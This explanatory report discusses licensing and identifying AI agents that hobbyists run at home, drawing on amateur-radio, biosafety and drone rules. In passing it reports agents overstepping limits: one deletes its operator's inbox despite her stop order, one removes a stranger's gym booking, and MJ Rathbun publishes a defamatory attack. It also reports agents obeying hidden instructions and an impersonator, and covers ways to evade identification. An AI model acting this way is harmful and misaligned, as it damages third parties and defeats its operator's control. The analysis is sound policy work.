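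No rule limits how many hours an automatic station may run. The limits concern what it does, where it does it and how strongly.

If an FCC regional director notifies the operator that an automatic station is transmitting improperly or causing harmful interference, automatic control must stop until the director approves its resumption. Most stations can still transmit with the amateur at the controls, but beacons must go silent. Amateur satellites must be able to stop transmitting by remote command whenever the FCC orders it.

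Relayed messages have rules of their own, because an unattended station may pass on something illegal that its operator never heard. In a message forwarding system, where several stations hand a message along, responsibility works as follows:

1. The control operator of the station where the message began is primarily accountable for its content.
2. The first station to forward it must either authenticate the station it came from or accept accountability for any violation in the message.
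3. Operators further along aren't accountable for what their stations forward inadvertently.
4. Once those later operators learn of a violation, they must stop forwarding the message.

A repeater's control operator likewise isn't accountable for violations that the repeater passes on inadvertently.

### The same rules for an unattended agent

The equivalents in this table are interpretations, since Part 97 has nothing to do with AI.

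| Radio rule | Equivalent for an agent | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Every station has a control operator | One person answers for everything the agent sends | The victims of the Cline update didn't know they had an agent |
| Only named kinds of station run unattended | Only named tasks run unattended | An operator can add a task in one sentence, and some agents schedule their own |
| Outside certain frequencies, a digital station only answers a station with a person in control | The agent may reply to people but not approach them first | The agent often can't tell a person from another agent |
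| A beacon has a power limit and one channel per band | The agent has a daily limit on posts and emails | The operator can open more accounts |
| Automatic control stops on the FCC's order | After an order, the operator must approve each action | The authority has to find the operator first |
| If the control link to a remotely commanded station malfunctions, transmission ends within three minutes | The agent pauses if its operator can no longer reach it | The operator can delete the code that does this |

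Two of these would be useful even without a licence. One is a pause after a lost connection, which would have suited Yue, who sent an order to stop from her phone that had no effect. The other is the milder form of the stop order, which bars operators from leaving the agent unattended but lets them continue the hobby. That seems about right for an operator whose agent has caused one moderate harm.

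The comparison is weakest on predictability. A repeater sends what it receives and a beacon repeats the same message, so their builders can check in advance whether they will comply with the rules. An agent writes new text each time, and no device or procedure can guarantee that the text won't be defamatory, though code can hold it back until a person has read it. If lawmakers took the radio definition literally, they could allow unattended operation only for tasks with outputs that code can check, such as a fixed alert to the operator or a report that stays on the same machine, and most hobbyists would find that too narrow.

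Under the relay rules, an agent that follows an outsider's hidden instructions is closer to the first forwarding station than to a repeater, because a repeater doesn't act on the messages it carries. That weakens any claim by the agent's operator to the protection that a repeater's operator has. The first forwarding station's operator must either authenticate the source or accept accountability. Applied to agents, this rule would encourage operators to let their agents take orders only from accounts that code has verified. An impersonator fooled one of Shapira's agents because the agent relied on a display name.

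Most web pages and emails, however, can't be authenticated. Nearly every operator would therefore have to accept accountability, which is close to strict liability for hijacking and would be hard on careful people. The duty to stop after learning of a violation is easier to apply to agents. MJ Rathbun's operator would have broken that duty by leaving the attack online after the complaints.

Amateurs can also hear one another. Part 97 bans messages encoded to obscure their meaning, with a few exceptions such as commands to satellites, so anyone with a receiver, including the volunteers who monitor the bands, can notice a violation. But most internet traffic is encrypted, so outsiders can judge an agent only by what it posts in public or sends to them. Banning encryption for agents would expose their operators' passwords and private mail.

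### Why amateurs accept the bargain

Amateur radio operators can't transmit anonymously, charge for their services or refuse an FCC inspection of their stations.

An amateur radio licence lets its holder do things that would otherwise be unlawful, above all transmit on the amateur bands at considerable power. It also lets them build their own equipment, which makes the exam worthwhile for people who took up the hobby to tinker. A licensee may build or modify an amplifier for an amateur station without FCC certification, but someone without an amateur licence needs that certification to build one that works below 144 MHz.

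Amateurs also share the bands. No amateur owns a frequency, and Part 97 requires everyone to cooperate in choosing channels. An amateur who transmits carelessly interferes with other amateurs, who are well placed to notice and have a reason to object. Most licensees gain more when others follow the rules than they lose by following the rules themselves.

Amateurs also value a licence because other operators expect it, and this reason may matter more for agents. An unlicensed transmitter works just as well, but its owner has few people to talk to, because the rules largely restrict amateurs to exchanging messages with other amateur stations. By contrast, many users of Citizens Band radio, which had no exam and offered little in return for a licence, ignored the requirement until the FCC dropped it.

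Agent operators have less reason to watch one another. Their agents do take up the scarce attention of people such as open-source maintainers, who have to read what agents submit. But when an agent wastes a maintainer's time, other operators barely notice. They begin to notice when a site reacts by banning all agents, and a licence that let careful operators back in might then interest them.

### What to offer someone who already has the weights

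A government could offer a hobbyist better legal protection, or access to places where other people decide who gets in, but it can't offer permission to run a model that is already on the hobbyist's computer.

US Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, a discussion draft from June 2026, comes closest to the first kind of exchange. It would require online platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers to open an interface to agents that act for a user. Providers of these agents would first have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), possibly by self-attestation. The FTC could remove providers that broke their duties, and platforms could turn away agents from unregistered providers. The draft's definition of a provider includes any "user who operates a custodial user agent on the user's own behalf", so a hobbyist with a local model could register and gain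 a right of access that no platform grants today.

The duties in the draft mostly protect the agent's user. The agent must safeguard the user's data, avoid foreseeable harm to the user, act with ordinary care and keep records that the user can see. A hobbyist who is both provider and user would owe most of these duties to themselves. The duties would do little for people in Shambaugh's position, whose best protection would be a clause letting a platform shut out an agent that repeatedly facilitates fraud or malicious activity.

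Warner introduced the bill on July 21, 2026, and it was before the Senate Commerce Committee when the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) wrote about it. The firm writes that the bill assumes consumers will get their agents from third-party providers, so home operators can't count on the clause in the draft. The bill also doesn't address agents that control the user's browser and act as the user. This gap weakens the offer considerably, because an operator who can send an agent through the ordinary website has no reason to register unless the official interface works much better or platforms get good at spotting agents that bypass it.

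Kevin Werbach, a legal scholar, would offer legal protection instead. Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, models a registry of agents on company law, with three tiers:

- Basic registration gives the agent a unique identifier.
- Standard registration gives it a defined legal status, with protections that include limited liability as an incentive to sign up.
- Full registration also requires a surety bond, which is money pledged in advance to pay claims, and an agreed way to settle disputes.

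Courts could lift the protection in cases of abuse, as they sometimes do with companies. Werbach expects the registry to give insurers the information they need, and insurance would then be another reason for people to register without a government mandate.

Limited liability would benefit an operator who already has the weights, whichever model the agent uses. But without a bond, victims would bear any losses above the limit, and a bond large enough to cover much of those losses would deter many hobbyists. A smaller reward, such as the presumption of reasonable care that Mehlman and colleagues suggested for biologists, would harm victims less because they could still rebut the presumption.

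*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that the EU has taken a first step towards registration, but only for providers of certain high-risk systems. The EU's register records that a system exists and who provides it. It doesn't tie the system's conduct to that record, and it leaves out other agents, probably the majority, such as a hobbyist's email sorter.

### Licensing the room instead of the person

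By contrast, the EU directive on contained use of genetically modified microorganisms requires anyone to notify the authorities before first using premises for such work. In the lowest risk class, further work in the same premises needs no new notification, as long as the user keeps a record of each risk assessment. Work in riskier classes requires more notice or prior consent.

Germany's Genetic Engineering Act allows genetic engineering only in facilities that the authorities have registered or approved, even at the lowest safety level. The facility also needs a qualified project leader, but passing a course doesn't entitle anyone to do the work at home. When American companies began selling home kits for altering bacteria, Germany's food safety office warned in January 2017 that using them to make modified organisms outside such a facility could bring a fine of up to €50,000. A hobbyist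 who can use a kit at home in California could therefore commit an offence by doing the same thing in Berlin.

Licensing premises makes sense for organisms because walls and procedures help contain them. Inspectors can visit a laboratory, and its operators can't relocate it quickly. Licensing premises also suits shared facilities, where one approval covers many members. For a person working alone, it amounts to a ban, since few people can turn a spare room into an approved laboratory.

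An agent's premises would be a home computer or a rented server. The operator can copy the agent's files to another machine in minutes, and most of the recorded harm came from what agents sent out or changed elsewhere. MJ Rathbun already ran on an isolated virtual machine, so an inspector of premises might well have approved the setup. Approval of premises could still suit a club with a large shared computer, which would have an address, a responsible officer and a reason not to move. Similarly, under Part 97, a club of at least four people can have a station licence in the name of one licensed trustee.

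### Licences for AI users and for agents

Several proposals would license people or agents more directly. Supporters of an "AI driver's licence" want users of advanced models to take a short course and pass a test, and want the companies that offer the models to check for the licence before giving access. This could work for hosted models, but when someone runs a model locally, no company is involved that could check for a licence. A check before the download would fail as soon as somebody shared the file.

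Bovell's *Should AI Agents Require a License?* proposes requiring a licence for agents that spend money, sign contracts or move assets, but not for those that only fill in forms. A licensing body modelled on Visa would verify the person behind the agent, who would be responsible for its mistakes. The body could revoke the licence for fraud or shut the agent down if it were hacked. Airlines and shops would check the licence before dealing with the agent.

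A licence that the seller checks suits agents run at home better than a driver's licence does, because the seller doesn't need to know where the model runs. The newsletter AI Frontiers describes a looser version, in which the other party decides how much to ask about an agent and asks more when a transaction is riskier. However, a payment card can already be traced to a verified person. The main benefits of the licence would be that the seller knows it is dealing with an agent and that someone can stop the agent without cancelling the card.

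*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, proposes that an outside body test each agent and certify the highest level of autonomy at which it may run. The essay defines five levels by how much the user is involved. At the lowest, the user directs the work and the agent helps on request. At the fourth, the user only approves consequential actions or helps when the agent is stuck, and at the fifth, the user can only watch and switch the agent off. The essay treats autonomy as a design choice, separate from capability, since a developer can make a very capable model ask before each step.

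That separation is useful for home-run agents. A weak local model that posts all night without review may need more attention than a strong one that drafts letters for its owner to send. But the certificate would go to the agent's developer, and it would need renewal whenever the agent's tools or surroundings changed. A hobbyist can change the tools every evening by installing a skill. The agents on Moltbook fetched new instructions every half-hour, so their certificates could have needed renewal just as often. Licensing the operator avoids this problem. An amateur radio licence belongs to the person, so it stays valid however often they rebuild their station.

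### Wheeler's objection

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017, thinks licensing is the wrong model for AI. His Brookings article *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024) responded to a proposal by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to license developers above a certain level of capability. Wheeler makes two main objections.

Wheeler's first argument is that licences protect the companies that hold them. In his experience, commercial spectrum licences kept competitors out and made the holders rich, and the holders then used their political power to weaken their public obligations. This is a good argument against licensing a handful of AI companies, but a much weaker one against a licence like the amateur one, which is open to practically anyone who passes an exam and gives nobody exclusive use of a frequency. Wheeler mentions amateur radio only in passing, as one of the services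 the FCC licenses.

The second objection is more serious for home-run agents. Open models aren't scarce like the airwaves, so Wheeler expects "pirate AI" to follow pirate radio. One pirate station the FCC shut down in his time was an ordinary laptop connected to a cheap transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. The FCC finds such stations using vehicles with direction-finding equipment. A pirate agent would be harder to find because it gives off no signal that these vehicles could follow, and its internet traffic may look like any other household's.

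Wheeler would rather have a new agency set standards for the effects of AI, whoever produces them. He compares this to the FCC's standards for devices that emit radio signals, which applied even to a talking Elmo doll. Regulating effects is sensible, but it doesn't solve the problem of pirates either, because an operator who can run an agent without a licence can also run one that breaks the standard. Unlike a standard, though, a licence burdens even operators whose agents do no harm.

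### What should trigger a licence

Lawmakers would have to choose what puts an operator in a licence class. Nobody has proposed requiring a licence for every home agent, and such a rule would be disproportionate for the several million people who use one to sort their email. The main candidate criteria are how long the agent runs unattended, whether it handles money, whether it contacts strangers and how capable its model is. The recorded incidents offer a rough test of these criteria, although at least one of the agents involved ran on a commercial model and none is known to have run on a local one.

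| Trigger | Yue's deleted inbox | MJ Rathbun | Gym booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than a day without human review | No, it was a live trial | Yes, unless a five-word reply counts as review | Probably not |
| Spending money | No | No known spending | Only if the booking cost money |
| Unreviewed contact with strangers | No | Yes | Only if changing a stranger's booking counts |
| Model capability | Depends on the threshold | Unknown, as the models are unnamed | Probably, since it used Claude |

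**Time unattended** is a poor measure of how much harm an agent can do. An agent could watch a weather forecast for a month harmlessly, while the gym agent caused harm on a single errand. The measure is also easy to evade, because an operator could press "approve" once a day without reading anything, and only the operator's own logs would show how long the agent had been unattended. The radio rules don't use time for this purpose.

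**Money** could trigger the licence requirement, since banks and shops already keep records of it. The rule would be easy to explain, and a spending threshold could exempt people whose agents order the occasional takeaway. But it misses most of the harm recorded so far. Amateur radio instead uses money to limit what licensees may do, since Part 97 bars nearly all paid communication. An agent licence might combine the two approaches, with a free class for hobbyists and a stricter one for agents that earn or spend significant sums.

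**Capability** would be the best predictor of the worst harms, such as break-ins by skilled attackers. Developers' licences often use computing power as a stand-in for it. The campaign group ControlAI, for example, proposes a licence for training any model with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. A common estimate of training compute, C, multiplies six by the number of parameters, N, and by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, D:

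C ≈ 6 × N × D

For a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, this gives about 7 × 10^23 operations, or a fourteenth of the threshold. The models that most people can run at home would therefore fall well below it. A lower threshold would soon be out of date, because developers keep making models of the same size more capable. Also, no one could check from outside which model an operator has loaded.

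**Contact with strangers** is closest to how radio licensing works. Americans need an amateur licence to transmit but not to listen. An agent that reads the web and reports to its operator is listening, while one that posts, comments or sends email to people its operator doesn't know is transmitting. The people who receive the messages are also the ones who might be harmed, and they can see that a message has arrived. The comparison isn't perfect, because an agent that only reads can still pick up hidden instructions, but an agent that can't send anything out can do little damage beyond its operator's own files.

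The trigger should exclude messages that a person has read and approved one at a time. Otherwise it would cover anybody who uses a model to help write a letter. A standing "allow always" permission shouldn't count as approval. Given the gym case, the trigger should probably also cover changes to other people's bookings, accounts or files, even if the agent writes to nobody. It would still miss Yue's case, which is acceptable because the emails she lost were her own.

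In the United States, such a licence would face a constitutional problem. Courts have let the government license broadcasters partly because frequencies are scarce, but the Supreme Court declined in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997) to extend that reasoning to the internet. In *Watchtower v. Village of Stratton* (2002), the Court struck down a town's requirement that people get a permit before going door to door to promote a cause. Requiring a permit to have an agent message strangers looks similar, at least where the agent spreads its operator's opinions rather than commercial messages, which have weaker protection.

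A private website has more freedom than a government to set conditions. GitHub or a forum could ask for proof that an operator had passed an exam before letting their agent post unreviewed, and operators who objected could go elsewhere. The licence would also gain the value that a call sign has among radio amateurs, because the people dealing with the agent would ask for it.

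## Making an agent traceable to a responsible person

A website that asked for an operator's exam certificate would first have to know whose agent it was dealing with. An agent identifier is a checkable label that links an agent to a responsible person, openly or under a pseudonym. A radio call sign is an open identifier because anyone can look up its holder. *Law at the Speed of AI* distinguishes identifiers that only show an agent's involvement from registration that also records who is legally responsible for it. Shambaugh knew from the start that an agent had attacked him, but he had no way to reach the person behind it.

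The name an agent gives itself doesn't help trace it to a responsible person. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes a hypothetical network intrusion in which the logs show an agent calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent", and warns against concluding that Anthropic told its models to break in. A hobbyist could give a small local model the same name by editing one line of SOUL.md.

### From registration to disclosure

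Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a design that suits private people fairly well. It came out of a workshop in August 2026 with 25 participants from universities, AI companies, standards bodies and regulators. It relies on a pairwise pseudonymous identifier, a code that stands for the operator without naming them. "Pairwise" means that each website gets a different code. The proposal leaves much of the engineering open, so the details about keys in this outline come from common practice in login systems:

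1. The operator proves their identity to a registry run by a third party and registers the agent. The registry stores a profile that includes the agent's models, the person it acts for and what that person has authorised.
2. The operator's computer generates a pair of linked keys for each site the agent will visit. It keeps the private key and sends the public one to the registry. The registry then signs a credential, which confirms that a verified person answers for whoever holds the private key.
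3. When the agent visits a site, it sends the credential and signs its request with the private key.
4. The site checks both signatures. It can ignore the agent's identity, confirm only that the identifier is valid, or ask the registry for parts of the profile.
5. If someone steals the key, or the operator loses the registration, the registry revokes the credential. Sites that ask the registry again will find this out.
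6. If the agent harms somebody, the victim can ask a court to order the release of the operator's name. A neutral escrow company could hold the name, so that a leak at the registry wouldn't expose it.

The OpenID Connect login standard gives one way to compute such a code:

identifier = H(site, account, secret)

H is a hash function, which turns any input into a fixed-length string that is impractical to reverse. The account is the operator's entry in the registry, and only the registry has the secret. GitHub and a cooking forum would receive different strings, so comparing their records would not produce a match. The agent would present the same string each time it returned to GitHub, so GitHub could recognise or ban it. The registry can recompute the string to find the operator.

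Even if a registry issues an agent a new identifier for every site, two sites can still link the agent by its home internet address, its writing style or the name it signs with. The registry also ends up with a list of the sites a person's agents visit, which may be more sensitive than anything the sites hold.

Giving an agent a different identifier on each site also makes bans less effective. If the cooking forum bans an agent, it can't use the identifier to warn GitHub. The forum would have to complain to the registry, which could revoke the agent's credentials everywhere. Hadfield and colleagues think the system could start without new laws or a new government body, but somebody would still have to judge those complaints and pay for the work.

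Home agents also change too often for a detailed profile to stay accurate. Agents can split into several versions or make identical copies, and an identifier has to keep track of them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends credentials that are limited in scope and time and that the agent can't transfer, with a new check whenever the underlying model changes. That is reasonable for a bank, but for hobbyists it would be simpler to register the person once, as with a radio licence, and let them issue credentials to their own agents, with no record of which model each one uses.

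American courts already have a procedure for identifying anonymous people online. In *Dendrite v. Doe No. 3* (2001), a New Jersey appeals court held that a company seeking to unmask its critics must try to notify them, quote the exact statements and produce evidence for its claim. The judge then weighs the strength of the case against the speaker's right to anonymity. Many other states use similar tests. Shambaugh might well have passed such a test because of the invented details, but a lawsuit takes months and costs money. A registry that forwarded his complaint to the operator without revealing a name would have been quicker.

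### Signed requests on the web

Web Bot Auth, a protocol for signing automated web requests, already lets an agent present a signature and a website check it. Cloudflare, whose network sits in front of many websites, proposed it in May 2025. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a working group of the IETF, which sets internet standards, adopted it as a draft on September 1, 2026.

*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes how an agent can sign its web requests. Whoever runs the agent publishes a public key at a web address they control. Each request then carries three extra lines: the signature, a list of what it covers and when it expires, and the address of the key. The receiving site fetches the key, checks the signature and can treat that address as the agent's identity from then on.

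A valid signature proves that someone with the key signed the request, but not who they are or whether the agent is benign. An operator can also abandon one address and start again at another. The draft has no way to revoke a key. An operator can delete a stolen key from the published list, but sites will accept it until their stored copies expire. Someone who intercepts a signature that covers only the site's domain can reuse it on that site until the signature expires. The draft recommends an expiry of no more than 24 hours, while Cloudflare suggests about a minute.

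Large companies account for most of the known signing:

| Company | What it signs | Whose identity a site learns |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Requests from ChatGPT's agent | OpenAI's |
| Google | Some requests from some agents on its own infrastructure | Google's |
| Amazon | Browser traffic from its AgentCore service, with one key for the whole service | Amazon's, until it introduces keys for individual customers |
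| Meta | A small share of requests from its Muse agent | Meta's |

Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* describes the company's signing of requests as a test. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports, based on research by the security company DataDome, that Meta began signing around October 12 without an announcement. On the receiving side, Cloudflare checks signatures across its network, and Vercel and Shopify also support Web Bot Auth. Visa and Mastercard have built payment systems for agents on the same protocol.

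None of these signatures identifies a private person. In November 2026, Cloudflare introduced a Hashed User ID, which lets a site block one abusive account behind a shared agent without blocking the agent's other users. It is the nearest thing in use to a pseudonymous identifier for an agent's user. But the agent's hosting company has to supply it, and Rijo (2026) writes in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* that Cloudflare's proposal mostly leaves aside agents that run on the user's own device, such as OpenClaw. Cloudflare has also announced a coalition to take agent identity to standards bodies, but hasn't named the members.

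A hobbyist could use Web Bot Auth without any of these companies. The software is free, and in one of the draft's examples, an agent belonging to a user called Alice signs with a key at her own web address. Alice would be traceable to some extent through the company that sold her the domain, if she gave it her real contact details. However, every site her agent visited would see the same address, so sites could combine their records about her. The draft advises against keys tied to a particular person because others could use them for tracking.

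Alice would also have trouble getting sites to recognise her signature. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* defines a "signed agent" as one whose infrastructure or browsing platform signs its requests and which follows Cloudflare's policy. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* criticises Cloudflare for requiring an application and a minimum volume of traffic for this status, and for delisting inactive agents. An agent that checks one person's email and a few shops might never reach the minimum. The IETF's draft format for listing signers, *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), could help sites find small operators' keys, but finding a key does not verify the person behind it.

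### NIST's project and proof of personhood

The US standards agency, NIST, has focused on companies. Its paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asks how to identify agents "in an enterprise architecture", whether an identity should last for one task or longer, and how to issue and revoke keys. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST also plans a demonstration project, which the project's page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists as soliciting comments. NIST has published a summary of the responses but no standard that an operator could follow.

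NIST staff members Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo explain in the agency's *Back to the Future* why consumers' agents are harder to trace. A company can give its own agents separate accounts, but a shop that deals with the public can't control how visitors' agents identify themselves. If people give agents their own passwords, the shop may not be able to tell an agent from a person. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is developing agent credentials bound to a user's identity, but the work is at an early stage. Fisher and Galluzzo also warn against letting an agent run under the user's local account, as OpenClaw normally does, because it can then impersonate the user.

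No federal law fills the gap, according to *AI Identity* (2026). In November 2025, an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) said it was too early to judge whether agent identities would work at scale. A year later, that assessment is out of date for large companies' hosted agents, at least on signing, but it still holds for agents run at home.

In *Personhood Credentials* (2024), Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues proposed credentials that prove someone is a real person without revealing which one. Each issuer would give a person at most one, and websites couldn't link a person's activity across sites even if they cooperated. The best-known attempt is World, co-founded by Sam Altman, which scans people's irises with a device called the Orb and had verified more than ten million people by 2025. In 2024, regulators in Spain and Hong Kong ordered it to stop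 collecting scans. By the end of 2026, EU countries must offer their citizens a digital identity wallet that supports pseudonyms.

These credentials would be most useful for limiting how many agents each person can have. If Moltbook had allowed five agents per verified person, its roughly 17,000 human accounts could have had at most 85,000 agents, instead of the 1.5 million it claimed. But if nobody can trace a credential to a name, a victim has nobody to sue. A person can also pass the check and then let an agent use the account, so the credential shows that a human was involved at some point, but not who wrote a particular message.

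### Leaving the identifier out

An operator with open weights controls all the software that would attach the identifier, so they can delete the code that signs requests and no hosting company will notice. The receiving site can't infer much from a missing signature, because most web requests, including nearly all those from human visitors, carry none. Meunier and Major stress that a missing signature isn't evidence of automation or evasion.

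A signed identifier is harder to copy than an unsigned one, because a forger needs the private key. But that key may be easy to steal, because many operators and agents have handled their other access keys carelessly. A thief could use it to make a careful hobbyist look responsible for an attack. Courts and registries should therefore treat a signature as good evidence of whose key signed a message, but weaker evidence of who sent it.

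Posing as a human is the easiest way for an agent to escape identification. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) warns public services and businesses that an agent using the operator's own browser and logged-in accounts may look exactly like the operator.

The usual reply is that sites can treat unidentified agents worse. A presentation to the IETF about Google's reCAPTCHA argues that the incentives already favor this. Systems that protect websites from abuse focus heavily on detecting automation, so they treat agents as "guilty by association". Useful agents will need special treatment to get through, and they could get it by identifying themselves.

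Whether this persuades an operator depends on three quantities. Let V be the value of a site's access to the operator, q the chance that an unidentified agent gets the same access anyway, and C the cost of identification, including lost privacy and greater legal exposure. An operator who only weighs costs and benefits will identify the agent if

(1 − q) × V > C

Suppose access is worth $20 a month to an operator and identification costs the equivalent of $5. If unidentified agents get through nine times out of ten, identification adds only $2 to the expected value of access, so the operator won't bother. If sites stop half of them, it adds $10 and registration is worthwhile. These figures are invented, but they show that the incentive depends as much on detection as on the reward. Better imitation of human browsing weakens the incentive because more unidentified agents get through.

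The incentive is probably strongest for purchases. Shops can refuse a suspicious payment, and the bank already knows the customer's name, so an identifier reveals little more about the operator. The incentive is much weaker for speech. MJ Rathbun published its attack on its own blog, where no other site's entry rules applied. If a site bans agents, as matplotlib effectively does for unsupervised contributions, an honest label gets the agent excluded, which makes deception more attractive. An operator who intends harm also faces a much higher C, because identification could lead to a lawsuit or prison.

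Sites may also find it hard to be strict. According to Rijo, Cloudflare's November paper argues that blocking intermediaries stops being practical once most traffic comes from agents. A site that rejected every unsigned request today would lose nearly all its human visitors unless it let them prove they were human, which would put the burden of overseeing agents on people who don't run them.

Loosemore suggests that services should verify agents that identify themselves, and should limit risky actions for everybody through spending caps, fresh confirmations, receipts and a way to undo mistakes. This seems the better approach for gyms and shops. It would have helped the person Andrew's agent removed from a waiting list, whether or not the gym knew an agent was involved.

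Identification can also create false confidence. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, argues that the new identity layer will let a site identify its visitors without settling whether to admit them. Cloudflare similarly notes that "there are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans." Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, add that an agent with a valid identity and all the right permissions can still act against its owner's wishes. An identifier therefore shouldn't be treated as proof that an agent is safe, but it is still just as valuable to a victim who needs to find the operator afterwards.

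### Registration and Remote ID for hobby drones

The United States has tested these ideas at full scale on amateurs who fly drones. In December 2015, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required hobbyists to register before flying a drone weighing more than 250 grams outdoors. Registration took a few minutes online and cost $5 for three years. Each owner received one number to put on all their drones. Nearly 300,000 people registered in the first 30 days, which suggests that many hobbyists will accept a rule this easy and inexpensive to follow.

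John Taylor, a model aircraft hobbyist, challenged the rule in court. In 2012 Congress had barred the FAA from issuing "any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft". In *Taylor v. Huerta* (2017), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., agreed that this covered registration and struck down the rule for hobbyists. The FAA offered hobbyists refunds and the deletion of their records. In December 2017 Congress restored the requirement in the annual defence bill, and it repealed the 2012 restriction the following year. The court had found only that the FAA lacked the authority to require registration, not that registration was unreasonable. A US agency that tried to register home agents under a general statute could expect a similar challenge.

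A number on a drone is useful only to someone who can get hold of the drone, so the FAA added Remote ID. This rule requires drones to broadcast an identification code, their position, speed and altitude, and the location of the pilot or the take-off point. Hobby drones under 250 grams are exempt, as are flights at approved club fields. Anyone nearby with a suitable phone can receive the signal, but only the FAA can match the code to a name in its register, which it shares with police. The code is close to a pseudonymous identifier, except that the broadcast can also show strangers where the pilot is. In *Brennan v. Dickson* (2022), the same appeals court rejected a privacy challenge to the rule, partly because people generally fly drones where others can see them.

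The rule applied to drone pilots from September 2023, but the FAA delayed enforcement until March 2024 because hobbyists couldn't get enough of the add-on broadcast modules and it had not approved enough club fields. Since then, compliance has been easiest for people who buy new drones, because manufacturers have to build the broadcast in, make it hard to tamper with and prevent take-off if it isn't working. Owners of older or home-built drones have to add a module themselves, and receivers can't be used to count those who don't. Home-run agents are like home-built drones because no manufacturer can stop them from starting without an identifier.

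Police use of the system has lagged further behind. In a 2024 review, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the police agencies it interviewed knew little about Remote ID or how to use it in investigations. The FAA was developing a way for them to look up registration details, but had no plan or timeline for releasing it. Hobbyists had paid for the equipment and given up some privacy before most police forces could use the data much. The same could easily happen with a registry of agents if operators were asked to sign up before police were trained or victims had a way to file complaints.

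The rules on access also changed after people had registered their drones. In June 2025, an executive order directed the FAA to take steps towards giving law enforcement automated, real-time access to the personal information behind Remote ID signals. That may be sensible for drones near airports, but operators who join an agent registry on the promise that their names will be released only under a court order would want that promise in a statute, since an agency could otherwise change the policy later.

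### Dean Ball's proposal and anonymous speech

Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, wants agents to have persistent identities because he expects some to become "self-sovereign", meaning that they pay for their own computing power, move between hosting companies and have no human owner who can switch them off. He thinks this is inevitable and that banning open-weight models wouldn't prevent it. He also thinks banning all self-sovereign agents could make matters worse, because agents shut out of lawful work would have more reason to turn to crime.

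Ball compares his proposed agent identifier to a Social Security number, which an American keeps for life. People could use it to trace an agent's actions to whoever is responsible, and in many cases the link to a human user would be mandatory. Agents with no human user would have their own identifiers, so businesses could blacklist the criminal ones and freeze their assets, while law-abiding ones could keep trading. The scheme would also require unique identifiers for human users. Ball doubts that the US government could lead such a project, given its record and the public's distrust of federal identification schemes, and suggests that a start-up or non-profit might have to build it.

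Even readers who don't expect self-sovereign agents have reason to support tying agents to people, because MJ Rathbun had an owner and was still untraceable. The case for blacklisting is weaker, since a blacklist only works if businesses refuse agents with no identifier. Ball also considers tying identity to the model, so that crimes by some self-sovereign agents could get every such agent on that model blacklisted. This would give AI systems that do alignment research a reason to align their successors well. But it would be unfair to hobbyists if businesses did the same to agents with owners, because thousands of people who run the same Llama or Qwen model at home would be penalized for what strangers' agents did.

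Ball also insists that the system must preserve anonymous speech, including anonymous social media accounts. He writes that a site could verify that a human had opened an account without learning who it was. He would not extend anonymity to large-scale cloud computing or orders for synthetic DNA. This distinction is sound because a political critic needs anonymity far more than someone ordering DNA does.

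American law strongly protects anonymous speech. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court sided with a woman fined for handing out unsigned leaflets about a school tax, and described anonymity as a shield from the tyranny of the majority. South Korea, by contrast, began requiring large websites in 2007 to verify the identity of people who posted comments. In 2011 hackers stole the personal details of about 35 million users of one company's sites, and the next year the Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the law. The court found no evidence that illegal posts had fallen meaningfully, and noted that users had moved to foreign sites.

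A pairwise pseudonym avoids part of the Korean problem, because websites never hold the names. It doesn't protect an operator whose government controls the registry or can pressure it. A dissident who registered an agent on China's planned platform, for example, would risk being identified by the government. Several competing registries in different countries would reduce this risk, but they would also let dishonest operators pick the one with the weakest checks.

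Ball's two aims conflict when an agent writes the posts on an anonymous account. If a person reads each post before it goes out, the post is that person's speech, and there is little reason to require more of the account than of any other anonymous account. If nobody reads the post first, the operator has a weaker claim to anonymity, because they may not agree with what the agent wrote. A site could ask for a pseudonymous identifier only on unreviewed posts and leave the operator's name with the registry. But the site would have to trust operators to say which posts they had read, and MJ Rathbun's operator could have claimed to have read them all.

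## Reporting incidents and near misses

An identifier is useful only after someone notices that an agent did something wrong and tells someone else. Most of what the public knows about private operators' agents comes from people who volunteered it. Summer Yue did so as an operator, Shambaugh as a victim and Jamieson O'Reilly as an outside observer. Operators, victims and observers know different parts of what happened and have different reasons to keep quiet.

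Near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, are the easiest to keep quiet about and may be the most useful to collect. *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, which calls for better data on laboratory accidents, argues that serious accidents are often rare outcomes of common mistakes, so people who hear about the mistakes can fix them before a serious accident happens. If an agent writes a defamatory post and fails to publish it only because a password has expired, its operator has learned as much as if the post had gone out.

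### Reports from observers

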